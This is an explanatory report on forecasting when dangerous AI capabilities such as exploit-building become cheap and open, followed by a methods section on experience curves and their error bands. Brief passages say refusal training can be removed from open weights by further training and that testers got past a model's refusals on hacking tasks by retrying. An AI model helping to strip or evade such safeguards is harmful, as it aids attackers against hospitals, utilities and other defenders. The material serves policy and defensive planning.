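# Forecasting when dangerous AI capabilities become cheap and widely available

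## What is being forecast and how to state it so that it can be checked

Forecasts of how AI capabilities spread estimate when an ability that only a few expensive AI systems have will become cheap and available to nearly anyone. They matter most for abilities that can do serious damage, such as building exploits (programs that use a flaw in software to break into it) or guiding people with little training through dangerous work in biology. At first, only the staff of one laboratory can use such an ability, and each use may cost thousands of dollars. Later the price falls, rivals catch up, and somebody publishes an equally capable model for download. The time this takes is roughly how long people who defend hospitals, banks or power grids have to prepare.

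A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Like other models, it consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests there. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the strongest have always been closed.

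### From one laboratory to a home computer

An ability typically passes through six stages, and each one removes something that had kept people out.

| Stage | Who can use the ability | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Its own staff | Decide not to release the model at all |
| Restricted partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Choose users, watch what they do, withdraw access |
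| Public paid service | Anyone who can pay and accepts the terms | Monitor, refuse requests, ban users, switch the model off |
| Cheaper services | The same public, with many more attempts for each dollar | The same, but every competing provider sets its own rules |
| Open weights on rented servers | Anyone who can rent and operate the hardware | Nothing that binds a person who has a copy |
| Home computer | Anyone with a good gaming machine | Nothing, and no server company sees the work either |

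The early stages can pass quickly. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). About 150 more organisations followed (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). By June the public could buy a model of the same class, with safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The order of the stages can also vary, and an open-weight model may well arrive before closed services become cheap.

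A model that anyone can download may still need rented servers because it is too large to run at home. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* gives the size of GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model of mid-2026, as 753 billion parameters. *Small models, big threats* (2026) sets the limit for models that suit low-cost hardware at 30 billion. Home users therefore usually get a capability later, when a smaller model has it. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer.

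Publishing the weights is the only step in the table that nobody can reverse. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, all of this depends on controlling access. Once the weights are public, people can keep copies on private machines that the developer cannot see. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but a person who has them can often remove it with further training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

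Releasing a model's weights also lets others train it further and draw out more capabilities. Z.ai built the successor to GLM-5.2 on the same base model, and its page *GLM-5.3* credits every gain to additional training, including more than doubled scores on exploitation tests. Others with the weights, the skill and enough computing power can attempt something similar. Release cannot be undone, so a forecaster can treat its date as the point after which the weights stay available. That does not settle whether a given release is a mistake, because AISI also lists real benefits of open weights, including private hosting and safety research that needs access to a model's internals.

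### Why the price falls while the leaders stay ahead

Leading laboratories increasingly keep their methods secret, and yet others reproduce their results within a few years at a fraction of the cost. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a small model. Let $i$ be the money a developer spends on computing to train an AI model, and $p$ the performance of the result. Then

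$$p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

The function $f_h$ turns dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function $f_a$ turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. Since both improve over time, so does their combination $f_c$, which the paper calls compute efficiency.

A better chip or training method has two effects. It reduces the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance achievable with a given amount of spending (the performance effect). The same improvement therefore lets a small company reach last year's best result and lets the richest laboratory exceed it.

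According to the paper, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or about 160-fold in four years. The drop was similar in the paper's own example, where training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

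Pilz and colleagues consider when three kinds of actor reach an unnamed "Capability X". A large investor in computing reaches it first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By the time the mid-sized company has X, the large investor has a stronger capability, which Heim and Pilz call Y in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. This is moderately good for defenders, because those who work with the leader may have better tools than their attackers. But if performance reaches a ceiling where further improvement adds nothing useful, the access effect continues and the followers catch up.

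The model omits several things that affect its dates. It assumes at first that everyone spends a constant amount and benefits equally from new methods. In fact, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms, and those firms have become reluctant to publish what they learn. Both facts slow followers down. The model also assumes that actors can use only AI models they train themselves. This probably has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, because a person who downloads published weights pays to run the AI model but not to train it. A date derived from training costs is therefore closer to a latest date than to a best guess, and one company's decision to publish its weights, or one successful theft of them, can bring it forward by years.

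Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's "performance", a directly measured quantity such as how well it predicts the next word, from its "capability", which is what it can do in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly, while capabilities can appear abruptly. A forecast based on a smooth cost curve can therefore be too late or too early about when smaller models will gain a capability.

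### The adaptation buffer

Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability a "critical period". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society should prepare for what AI models can do as well as try to change what they can do. In a 2025 newsletter essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences against it.

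Toner's argument rests on a distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, so a government concerned with the frontier needs to watch only a handful of companies. But the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls each year, so a government concerned with a fixed capability, such as a novice's ability to attack a power grid, has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until regulators must monitor everyone who owns a large plot of land. Most worries about misuse concern a fixed level of ability, so permanent restriction is unlikely to work, and it is more useful to forecast how long the delay will last before that ability spreads.

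Holding back open releases for a while lengthens a buffer by delaying its end. A clear forecast of a capability also lengthens it, because preparation can start before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner cautions that the buffer may still be too short, because someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, or the operators of critical infrastructure may be too slow to change. Six months is plenty of time for a browser maker that ships updates every few weeks, but very little for a utility that replaces its control systems every twenty years.

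### Making the question checkable

In April 2026 Alex Stamos, who formerly led security at Facebook and Yahoo, told the newsletter Platformer in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that there were "something like six months before the open-weight models catch up" in finding bugs. This works well as a warning but is hard to score, because it could mean catching up with the closed models of April or with whatever closed models exist in October, which would be far more demanding. In a talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference, Ahmad Osman forecast more precisely that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, or late 2027. Osman specified a reference model, a machine and a date, but not the test for deciding whether a model is as capable as GLM-5.2.

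A forecast that two people who disagree could both accept as settled has answers to these questions:

1. Which task stands for the capability?
2. How often must the model succeed, and in how many attempts?
3. Is the price per token, per attempt or per successful result?
4. Does the price include hardware, staff and setup?
5. Do the developer's safeguards have to be absent, or beaten?
6. Who must be able to do it, with what skill, budget and machine?
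7. Whose published result settles the matter, and what happens if nobody publishes one?

The choice of task probably affects the forecast most. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish three skills: finding a flaw, turning it into a building block for an attack, and combining such blocks into a complete attack. They were worried by Mythos Preview's skill at the last two. Results also differ between short and long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short exercises, and one almost seven months older on long simulated intrusions. *How far behind are open models* reports that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Forecasters should therefore prefer the task closest to the act they fear, on a test that developers have not seen.

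Reliability can shift a date just as far. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, describes models by time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate $p$ as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

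where $h$ is the horizon at 50% and $\beta$ describes how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. Take $\beta = 1$ for easy arithmetic. A model that completes four-hour tasks half the time then completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and its horizon at 99% is under two and a half minutes. If horizons doubled every six months, the date for "does it four times out of five" would fall a year after the date for "does it half the time". Demanding near-certainty has another drawback. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the difficulty), so a question at that level might never get an answer.

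How much reliability matters depends on whether the user can tell success from failure. An exploit works or it doesn't, so an attacker can run a model ten times and keep the one result that worked. For such tasks the natural measure is the price of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{cost of a success} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{probability that an attempt succeeds}},$$

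which is infinite for a model that never succeeds. The formula assumes independent attempts on one particular problem. Applied to an average over many problems it can mislead badly: a model with a 20% average may solve one fifth of the problems every time and the others never, and no number of retries will help with those.

Developers quote prices per token (a fragment of a word), but these are a weak guide to the price of solving a task. AISI priced a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, less than a twofold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, the figures were $15.17 and $6.12 per task, a 2.5-fold difference. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the difference instead shrinks, from about 71-fold per run to about 45-fold per solved task. Even the per-task figures make the weaker model look better than it is, because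 they leave out every task it fails.

Startup costs also matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report in which an open-weight model built browser exploits for roughly $1,000 each. That figure is a fair guide to what the next exploit would cost a criminal group with its own engineers. A newcomer would also have to find engineers, connect the model to the right tools and learn to recognise a useful result. Forecasts about professional attackers should therefore use the marginal cost, while forecasts about novices should add the fixed cost of getting started, which may fall much more slowly than token prices.

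Safeguards can make a model publicly available before its dangerous capabilities are available for attacks. The public version of Anthropic's Mythos-class model, for example, automatically passes risky requests to a weaker model. A forecast of when the capability becomes "available" could therefore resolve to June 2026 if it means publicly available, or remain open if it means available for attacks. The forecast should state whether a user who gets past the safeguards counts, and after how much effort. It should also state whether vetted users count, because Anthropic has offered qualified security professionals a version with fewer blocks since October 2026.

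"Anyone" also needs a precise definition. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would normally need, from a technical worker with little security knowledge to an expert with ten years or more, and a forecaster can use that scale to describe the user. The forecast should also set a minimum speed for the machine, because without one, a 753-billion-parameter model already counts as running at home. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a program called colibri runs that model, GLM-5.2, on about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of it from disk, which makes it much slower.

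The last item on the list can decide close cases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and released its weights only after two weeks of testing with security partners. The start date can also vary, since some of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. A few weeks at either end are a noticeable share of a buffer of four to seven months.

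### One question in three wordings

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a developer starts selling a model that can do a dangerous task. Each attempt costs $1,000, and one in five succeeds. Suppose also that the price of an attempt falls fivefold a year, the success rate stays the same, and open-weight models follow the same price curve six months behind. A fivefold fall is the slow end of the 5 to 10 times a year that *The Price of Progress* (2025) found for a fixed level of performance on standard tests. Everyone agrees on these assumptions, and the question is when the task will cost less than $100.

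The waiting time in years is $\ln(C_0/C^*)/\ln 5$, where $C_0$ is the cost at the start and $C^*$ is the threshold of $100.

| What must cost less than $100 | Cost at the start | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with any model on sale | $1,000 | 17 months | June 2028 |
| One success, failed attempts included, with any model on sale | $5,000 | 29 months | June 2029 |
| One success, failed attempts included, with an open-weight model | $5,000 | 29 months, plus the 6-month lag | December 2029 |

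All three are fair readings of "when will this cost less than $100?", and the earliest and latest answers are 18 months apart. If prices fall tenfold a year, the gap is still 14 months. It would be smaller if success rates also rose, as they often do, because the price of a success approaches the price of an attempt as failures become rare. Even so, two forecasters who agree on every fact could argue about the date for a long time before noticing that they are reading the question differently.

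A wording that leaves little room for dispute could be: "Before 1 July 2029, will AISI or Epoch AI publish a result in which an open-weight model solves at least half the tasks in a named private test, for less than $100 per solved task, counting failed attempts and server rental at list prices but not staff time?" This question is clumsy and covers only one narrow thing, but it will have a definite answer on 1 July 2029 if the forecaster decides in advance whether silence from both organisations counts as a "no" or voids the question.

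### Ability on a test and harm in the world

Even a well-worded forecast of this kind predicts when an ability will appear, and damage may come much later or not at all. Tests are usually easier than real targets. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and AI systems did worse on the messier ones. Real software also gets updated, so a model can keep passing a fixed test after its attacks stop working on the current version. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that Mythos Preview's successful attacks on the Firefox browser relied on two bugs that Mozilla has since fixed. Against a version without those bugs, the model generally made only partial progress.

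Some errors understate the danger instead. AISI did not try to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, but a determined attacker would. Lower prices can also do harm without any new ability. Understanding AI observes that for about twenty years, a motivated and well-funded group could probably have broken into most systems, but often did not bother because skilled people cost too much. A small clinic or a town's water company may have been safe because attacking it wasn't worth a hacker's time, and a fall in price removes that protection.

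Harm requires people who want to cause it, and there is less evidence about them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence that attackers use such tools, but not of how often they do or how much worse the attack was than it would have been without AI. A forecaster whose reader cares about damage should therefore first forecast when the ability will be available, then separately estimate how many people will use it, against which targets, and how many of those targets will still have the flaw.

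## How to fit an experience curve and state its error

Every date in the three-wordings example depended on the assumption that the price of an attempt falls fivefold a year. A forecaster who has a record of past prices can do better by fitting an experience curve to it and extending that curve. People have done this since 1936, when Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell steadily as a factory built more of them, but they have mostly drawn a single line without estimating how far off it might be. The size of the error matters to anyone planning a defence, because a buffer of two years, give or take a month, requires different preparations than one of between six months and five years.

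### Cost against production, and cost against time

According to Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is the number of units made so far:

$$c = A\,x^{-\omega}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a unit, $x$ is cumulative production, $A$ is the cost of the first unit and $\omega$ determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\omega}$, so the learning rate is $1 - 2^{-\omega}$. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same conversion for the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

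A learning rate of 20%, which early studies tended to find, means that $2^{-\omega} = 0.8$, so $\omega \approx 0.32$. Increasing production tenfold then cuts the cost to $10^{-0.32}$, or about 48%, of its original level, and increasing it a hundredfold cuts the cost to about 23%. Only the ratio matters, so going from 1,000 units to 10,000 cuts the cost by the same percentage as going from 1 million to 10 million. However, 20% is not a safe default. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) attribute that figure to the choice of products in the early studies, and learning rates vary widely across their own 51 technologies.

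The generalised Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. It applies the same idea to the cost of any technology, with time in place of production:

$$c = A\,e^{-\mu t}$$

A $\mu$ of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 9.5% a year. In both formulas a positive $\omega$ or $\mu$ means a falling cost, although some of the papers use the opposite sign. If all production stopped, cost would stop falling under Wright's law but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law.

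### Why the data rarely separate the two laws

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows at a constant rate $g$, so that $x = B\,e^{gt}$. Putting this into Wright's law gives

$$c = A\,(B\,e^{gt})^{-\omega} = A\,B^{-\omega}\,e^{-\omega g t},$$

which is Moore's law with $\mu = \omega g$. The figures for solar modules show how well this can work. Lafond and colleagues estimated $\omega = 0.380$ and a growth rate of 0.318, and the product is 0.121. Measured directly from prices over time, $\mu$ was also 0.121.

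Solar is not an exception. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, looked at 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Cumulative production is a running total, so one good or bad year barely moves it. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this: if yearly production has growth rate $g$ and volatility $\sigma_q$, the growth of the running total has variance

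$$\sigma_x^2 \approx \sigma_q^2 \tanh(g/2),$$

which is much smaller than $\sigma_q^2$ unless growth is extremely fast. For primary aluminium, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of about 0.26 in logarithms, and the growth of cumulative production only 0.04. A series that smooth looks almost exactly like the calendar, so a good fit to Wright's law is weak evidence that production drives cost.

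Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when growth slows. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual path of a successful technology as an S-curve, with a long phase of exponential growth before the market fills up. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) calculates that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth has to slow before then. The median cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for slower growth. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, and the paper leaves open which law to use for a maturing technology.

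### A random walk with drift

The traditional way to fit Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithm of cost plotted against time. This treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a price that is high this year should be back on the line next year. Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar electricity this way. Prices had recently risen above the trend, so their forecast drops suddenly in the first year.

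Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat cost as a random walk with drift instead. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \mu + n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the volatility. A shock now stays in the price for good, and the next year's change starts from wherever the price has ended up. Forecasts made this way were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

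The method is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a service cost $100, $82, $74, $50, $45 and $33 in six successive years.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each cost and compute the yearly changes. Six prices give $m = 5$ changes.
2. Average the changes to get the drift. Everything between the first and last price cancels, which leaves $\hat\mu = (y_{t-m} - y_t)/m$. Here $\hat\mu = 0.222$, a fall of about 20% a year.
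3. Measure how far the changes scatter around that average. With $\Delta y_i$ for the change in year $i$, the estimate is $\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum(\Delta y_i + \hat\mu)^2$. Here $\hat\sigma = 0.128$.
4. Extend the trend from the latest price: $\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t - \hat\mu\tau$ for a date $\tau$ years ahead. Three years ahead this gives $17. This is a median, so the cost is as likely to end up above it as below.
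5. Put a margin around the median. The forecast error has variance $\sigma^2(\tau + \tau^2/m)$. Use $\hat\sigma$ for $\sigma$, and take the width of the range from a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

The variance has two terms. The first, $\tau$, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new shock, and because the shocks partly cancel, their combined variance grows only in proportion to time. This term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The second, $\tau^2/m$, comes from error in the estimated trend. The trend estimate is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its variance is $\sigma^2/m$. Forecasting $\tau$ years ahead multiplies the error by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$.

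The terms are equal when $\tau = m$. When a forecast reaches less far ahead than the data reach back, most of the expected error comes from new shocks. In longer forecasts, most of it comes from having the wrong trend.

The Student t distribution is needed because $\hat\sigma$ is also an estimate. It has fatter tails than the normal curve, especially with few data points. With five changes, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard deviations either side of the median, rather than the normal curve's 1.96.

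| Years ahead | Median cost | Shock term $\tau$ | Trend term $\tau^2/m$ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26 | 1 | 0.2 | $18 to $39 |
| 3 | $17 | 3 | 1.8 | $8 to $37 |
| 5 | $11 | 5 | 5 | $4 to $33 |

Although the service has become cheaper in every year on record, the 95% range for its price three years ahead includes prices above today's $33. A forecaster who used the normal curve would have given a range of $10 to $29, which excludes any price increase. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities usually want the probability of crossing a threshold, which the calculation behind the first range also gives. The chance that the service costs less than $20 in three years is about 71%.

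A forecaster should first check that there is a trend. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The formula describes technologies that are improving, and a forecaster cannot use it to determine whether a new technology is one of them.

### Shocks that run on

The simple formula treats the shocks of successive years as independent. In practice they tend to be positively correlated, so an unusually good year often follows another. This is partly because yearly prices are often averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes correlated even if the underlying shocks are independent. Positively correlated shocks move the price further from the trend than independent ones would, so the simple formula gives ranges that are too narrow.

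Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each shock return the following year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -\mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

They leave the central forecast alone and change only its margin. The error variance becomes $\sigma^2 A^*/(1+\theta^2)$, where $A^*$, slightly rearranged, is

$$A^* = \left[(1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right]\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) - 2\theta.$$

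Setting $\theta = 0$ gives back the simple formula. For long forecasts from long records, the correction multiplies the variance by roughly $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$.

Choosing $\theta$ is the least satisfactory part of the method. Most price records are too short to measure it, and for eight of the 53 remaining technologies the estimate went to plus or minus one, a sign that the estimation had failed. Farmer and Lafond therefore use one value for every technology. The usable estimates average 0.25, but a value of 0.63 is needed to match the size of the errors in their hindcasts. Compared with setting $\theta$ to zero, 0.63 widens the ranges by about 38% in the long run and 0.25 widens them by about 21%. The higher value is less likely to understate the error, though it may also be making up for other faults in the model.

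Their forecast for solar modules starts from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and uses 33 yearly changes, a drift of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt. The chance that modules cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013 is 5% with $\theta = 0.63$, but little more than 1% with $\theta = 0$ and the same other inputs.

In the six-price example, the correction widens the three-year range from $8–$37 to about $6–$44. The wider range is only a rough guide, because the corrected formula is an approximation that works reasonably well with more than about 15 data points and less well with fewer.

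### The same method for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues carry the method over to Wright's law. Instead of asking how far cost falls each year, they ask how far it falls for a given growth in experience. Let $X_t$ be the change in the logarithm of cumulative production in year $t$. Then

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -\omega X_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is again a random shock, with standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$. The estimate of $\omega$ comes from a regression through the origin, which means that a year without production should on average bring no change in cost:

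$$\hat\omega = -\frac{\sum X_i\,\Delta y_i}{\sum X_i^2}.$$

To forecast, multiply $\hat\omega$ by the expected growth in the logarithm of cumulative production and subtract the result from the latest log cost. The error variance is

$$\sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X_i\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X_i^2}\right).$$

If production grows at the same steady rate in the past and the future, the fraction is exactly $\tau^2/m$ and the formula is the one for Moore's law. If future growth is twice as fast as past growth, the fraction is four times as large, because the forecaster is extrapolating from the same evidence over twice as much new experience. Irregular past growth helps because it shows how cost responds to different amounts of production, but cumulative production is smooth, so forecasters rarely have this advantage.

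The correction for shocks that run on works as before. Lafond and colleagues call the fraction $\rho$ and use the average across their technologies, 0.19. For long records and distant dates they offer a shorter formula,

$$\sigma_\eta^2\,\frac{(1+\rho)^2}{1+\rho^2}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

and in their solar forecast it gives almost the same ranges as the full one.

The Wright's law formula treats future production as known, so its forecast range leaves out any error in predicting production. A forecaster who is unsure about production has to run several scenarios and will get a wider range. Records also tend to start after production did, so they miss some early output. Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing output by assuming that production had always grown at its later average rate, which makes earlier production equal to the first recorded year's output divided by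 the growth rate. If the records start at 1,000 units a year and output grows by 25% a year, they add 4,000 units to the total. For slow-growing products the addition is very large, and the results can look strange. American milk has an estimated learning rate of 83%, even though its cost measure improves by only about 2% a year, because its cumulative production takes so long to double.

### What the forecaster has to choose

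A forecaster who has prices but no production figures has to fit cost against time, as Moore's law does. If both are available, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for business-as-usual forecasts. Wright's law is more useful when production is about to change course, or when the reader can influence it. Researchers disagree about how far to trust Wright's law. Alberth (2008) found it vastly better than a time trend, while Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs still fell exponentially in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. Running both models takes little work, and a large gap between their results means that the answer depends on future production.

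A longer data window is better if the rate of progress never changes, but if the rate does change, older data is misleading. Farmer and Lafond used only five changes for most of their tests, because short windows let them make more forecasts. When they lengthened the window to 16, errors shrank about as much as a constant rate would predict, which favours using all the data. The case for doing so is weaker for a technology whose rate of progress has visibly shifted. It is worth carefully checking the first and last prices in any window, because they alone determine the drift. The last price is also the forecast's starting point, so an error in it affects the forecast twice. If the service in the example had cost $40 in its final year rather than $33, the three-year median would be $23 rather than $17.

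The precision of the estimated trend depends on how many years the data cover, not on how often the price was recorded. If shocks are independent, the formula gives exactly the same error variance for a date three years ahead whether the data are five yearly changes or sixty monthly changes over the same five years. Monthly data do give a better estimate of the volatility, which lowers the multiplier for a 95% range from 2.78 to about 2.0.

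Volatility can be estimated from the technology's own record or from many technologies together. An estimate from only five changes is imprecise. In the example, the estimate of 0.128 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.37. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, roughly following $\sigma = 0.02 + 0.76\mu$. For the example this gives 0.19, about 50% higher than the estimate from the service's own record. A forecaster whose record is short and shows low volatility should probably favour the pooled value, because a few years of small changes can easily occur by chance.

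But the pooled line is based on technologies that improved more slowly than AI. The fastest of them, DNA sequencing, had a drift of 0.84. *The Price of Progress* found that AI prices fell fivefold to tenfold a year, which corresponds to a drift of 1.6 to 2.3. Extending the line to 1.6 gives a volatility of about 1.2, so an ordinary shock in a single year could more than triple the price or cut it by more than two thirds, relative to trend. That estimate might be right, but no technology in the set improved fast enough to check it.

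The forecaster also has to decide whether to fit one curve to the whole cost or a separate curve to each part. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power and found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, while the rest of the investment, such as other equipment, installation and permits, had not become cheaper. Their forecast therefore levels off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, whereas a single curve would keep falling below that. The cost of a cyberattack could level off in the same way if the price of running a model collapses but the price of skilled staff does not. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports a similar problem for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Different but defensible ways of setting up the curve gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. The error formula leaves out this uncertainty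 because it takes the form of the curve as given.

### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus argued in 2014 that learning rates mix up two things: what producers learn by producing, and progress that would have come anyway, for instance from discoveries in other industries. Falling prices also raise demand, so some of the link between production and cost runs from cost to production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the model behind this. Cost depends on both experience and time,

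$$c = c_0\,x^{-b}\,e^{-at},$$

where $b$ is the true effect of experience and $a$ is the rate of outside progress. Demand grows at a rate $d$ by itself and also rises by $\varepsilon$ per cent for each 1% fall in price. If production grows exponentially, someone who fits Wright's law to the results will find

$$\omega = \frac{a + bd}{a\varepsilon + d},$$

which equals $b$ only when there is no outside progress.

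The mistake can be large. Suppose $b = 0.15$ (a true learning rate of 10%), outside progress is 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year and $\varepsilon = 1$. Costs then fall by 7.6% a year and production grows by 17.6% a year, so the fitted $\omega$ is 0.43, which corresponds to a learning rate of 26%. A government that relied on this estimate and paid to double cumulative production would expect costs to fall by a quarter, but the doubling would reduce them by only a tenth.

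A forecaster does not need to know how much of the fall in cost is due to experience, as long as demand and outside progress carry on as before. Production then keeps growing by 17.6% a year, and the fitted curve correctly predicts a 7.6% annual fall in cost. Way and colleagues take this view, using experience as a measurable stand-in for effort and research rather than as the direct cause. However, the fitted curve is reliable only while the mix of causes stays the same. If production stopped growing, the curve would predict no further progress, but costs would still fall by 5% a year. A forecaster therefore needs $b$ itself to predict what happens if a government restricts or subsidises production.

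Estimating $b$ takes unusual data, in which production did not simply grow over time. Lafond and colleagues used data on American military production in the Second World War, when the needs of the battlefield largely set demand. Output of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the hours of work per car continued to fall. In three datasets, outside progress accounted for 33%, 54% and 60% of the fall in cost, and experience for most of the rest. They had to guess how much factories had produced before the war, but the outside share stayed below about 70% under a wide range of guesses. Experience therefore seems to lower costs, by perhaps half as much as a simple learning rate suggests, with large differences between products.

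For an ordinary forecast, it is better to use either production or time as the cause of cost changes than to combine them. Nagy and colleagues tested Nordhaus's model, which combines them, and found that it fitted past costs well but made large and inconsistent errors on costs outside the data used to fit it. When records are short and production and time rise together, their effects can't be separated, so small accidents in the past data lead to large forecast errors.

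## How accurate experience curves have been for other technologies

A forecast and the formula for its expected error can both be wrong, so researchers test them with hindcasts. They pick a past date, hide all later data, make a forecast and compare it with what happened. They have done this thousands of times for products ranging from beer to transistors. Forecasts a few years ahead were usually close enough to be useful, and their errors were about as large as a simple theory predicts. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from technologies that kept improving, which nobody could have known on the date of the forecast.

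### Rival laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth, Goddard's law, relates cost to the current year's production, on the assumption that costs fall because of economies of scale rather than experience. The other two were Nordhaus's model, which uses time and cumulative production, and a model by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which uses annual and cumulative production.

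The records covered between 10 and 39 years. For each past year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every formula to the data before it and forecast the cost in every later year on record. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, so predicting double the actual cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half of it.

Nordhaus's model was excluded because its forecasts were erratic, and the other five formulas performed almost equally well. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, while Moore's law and the Sinclair model did worse over long ones. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains more from finding out how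 erratic a technology's costs are than from choosing the right formula.

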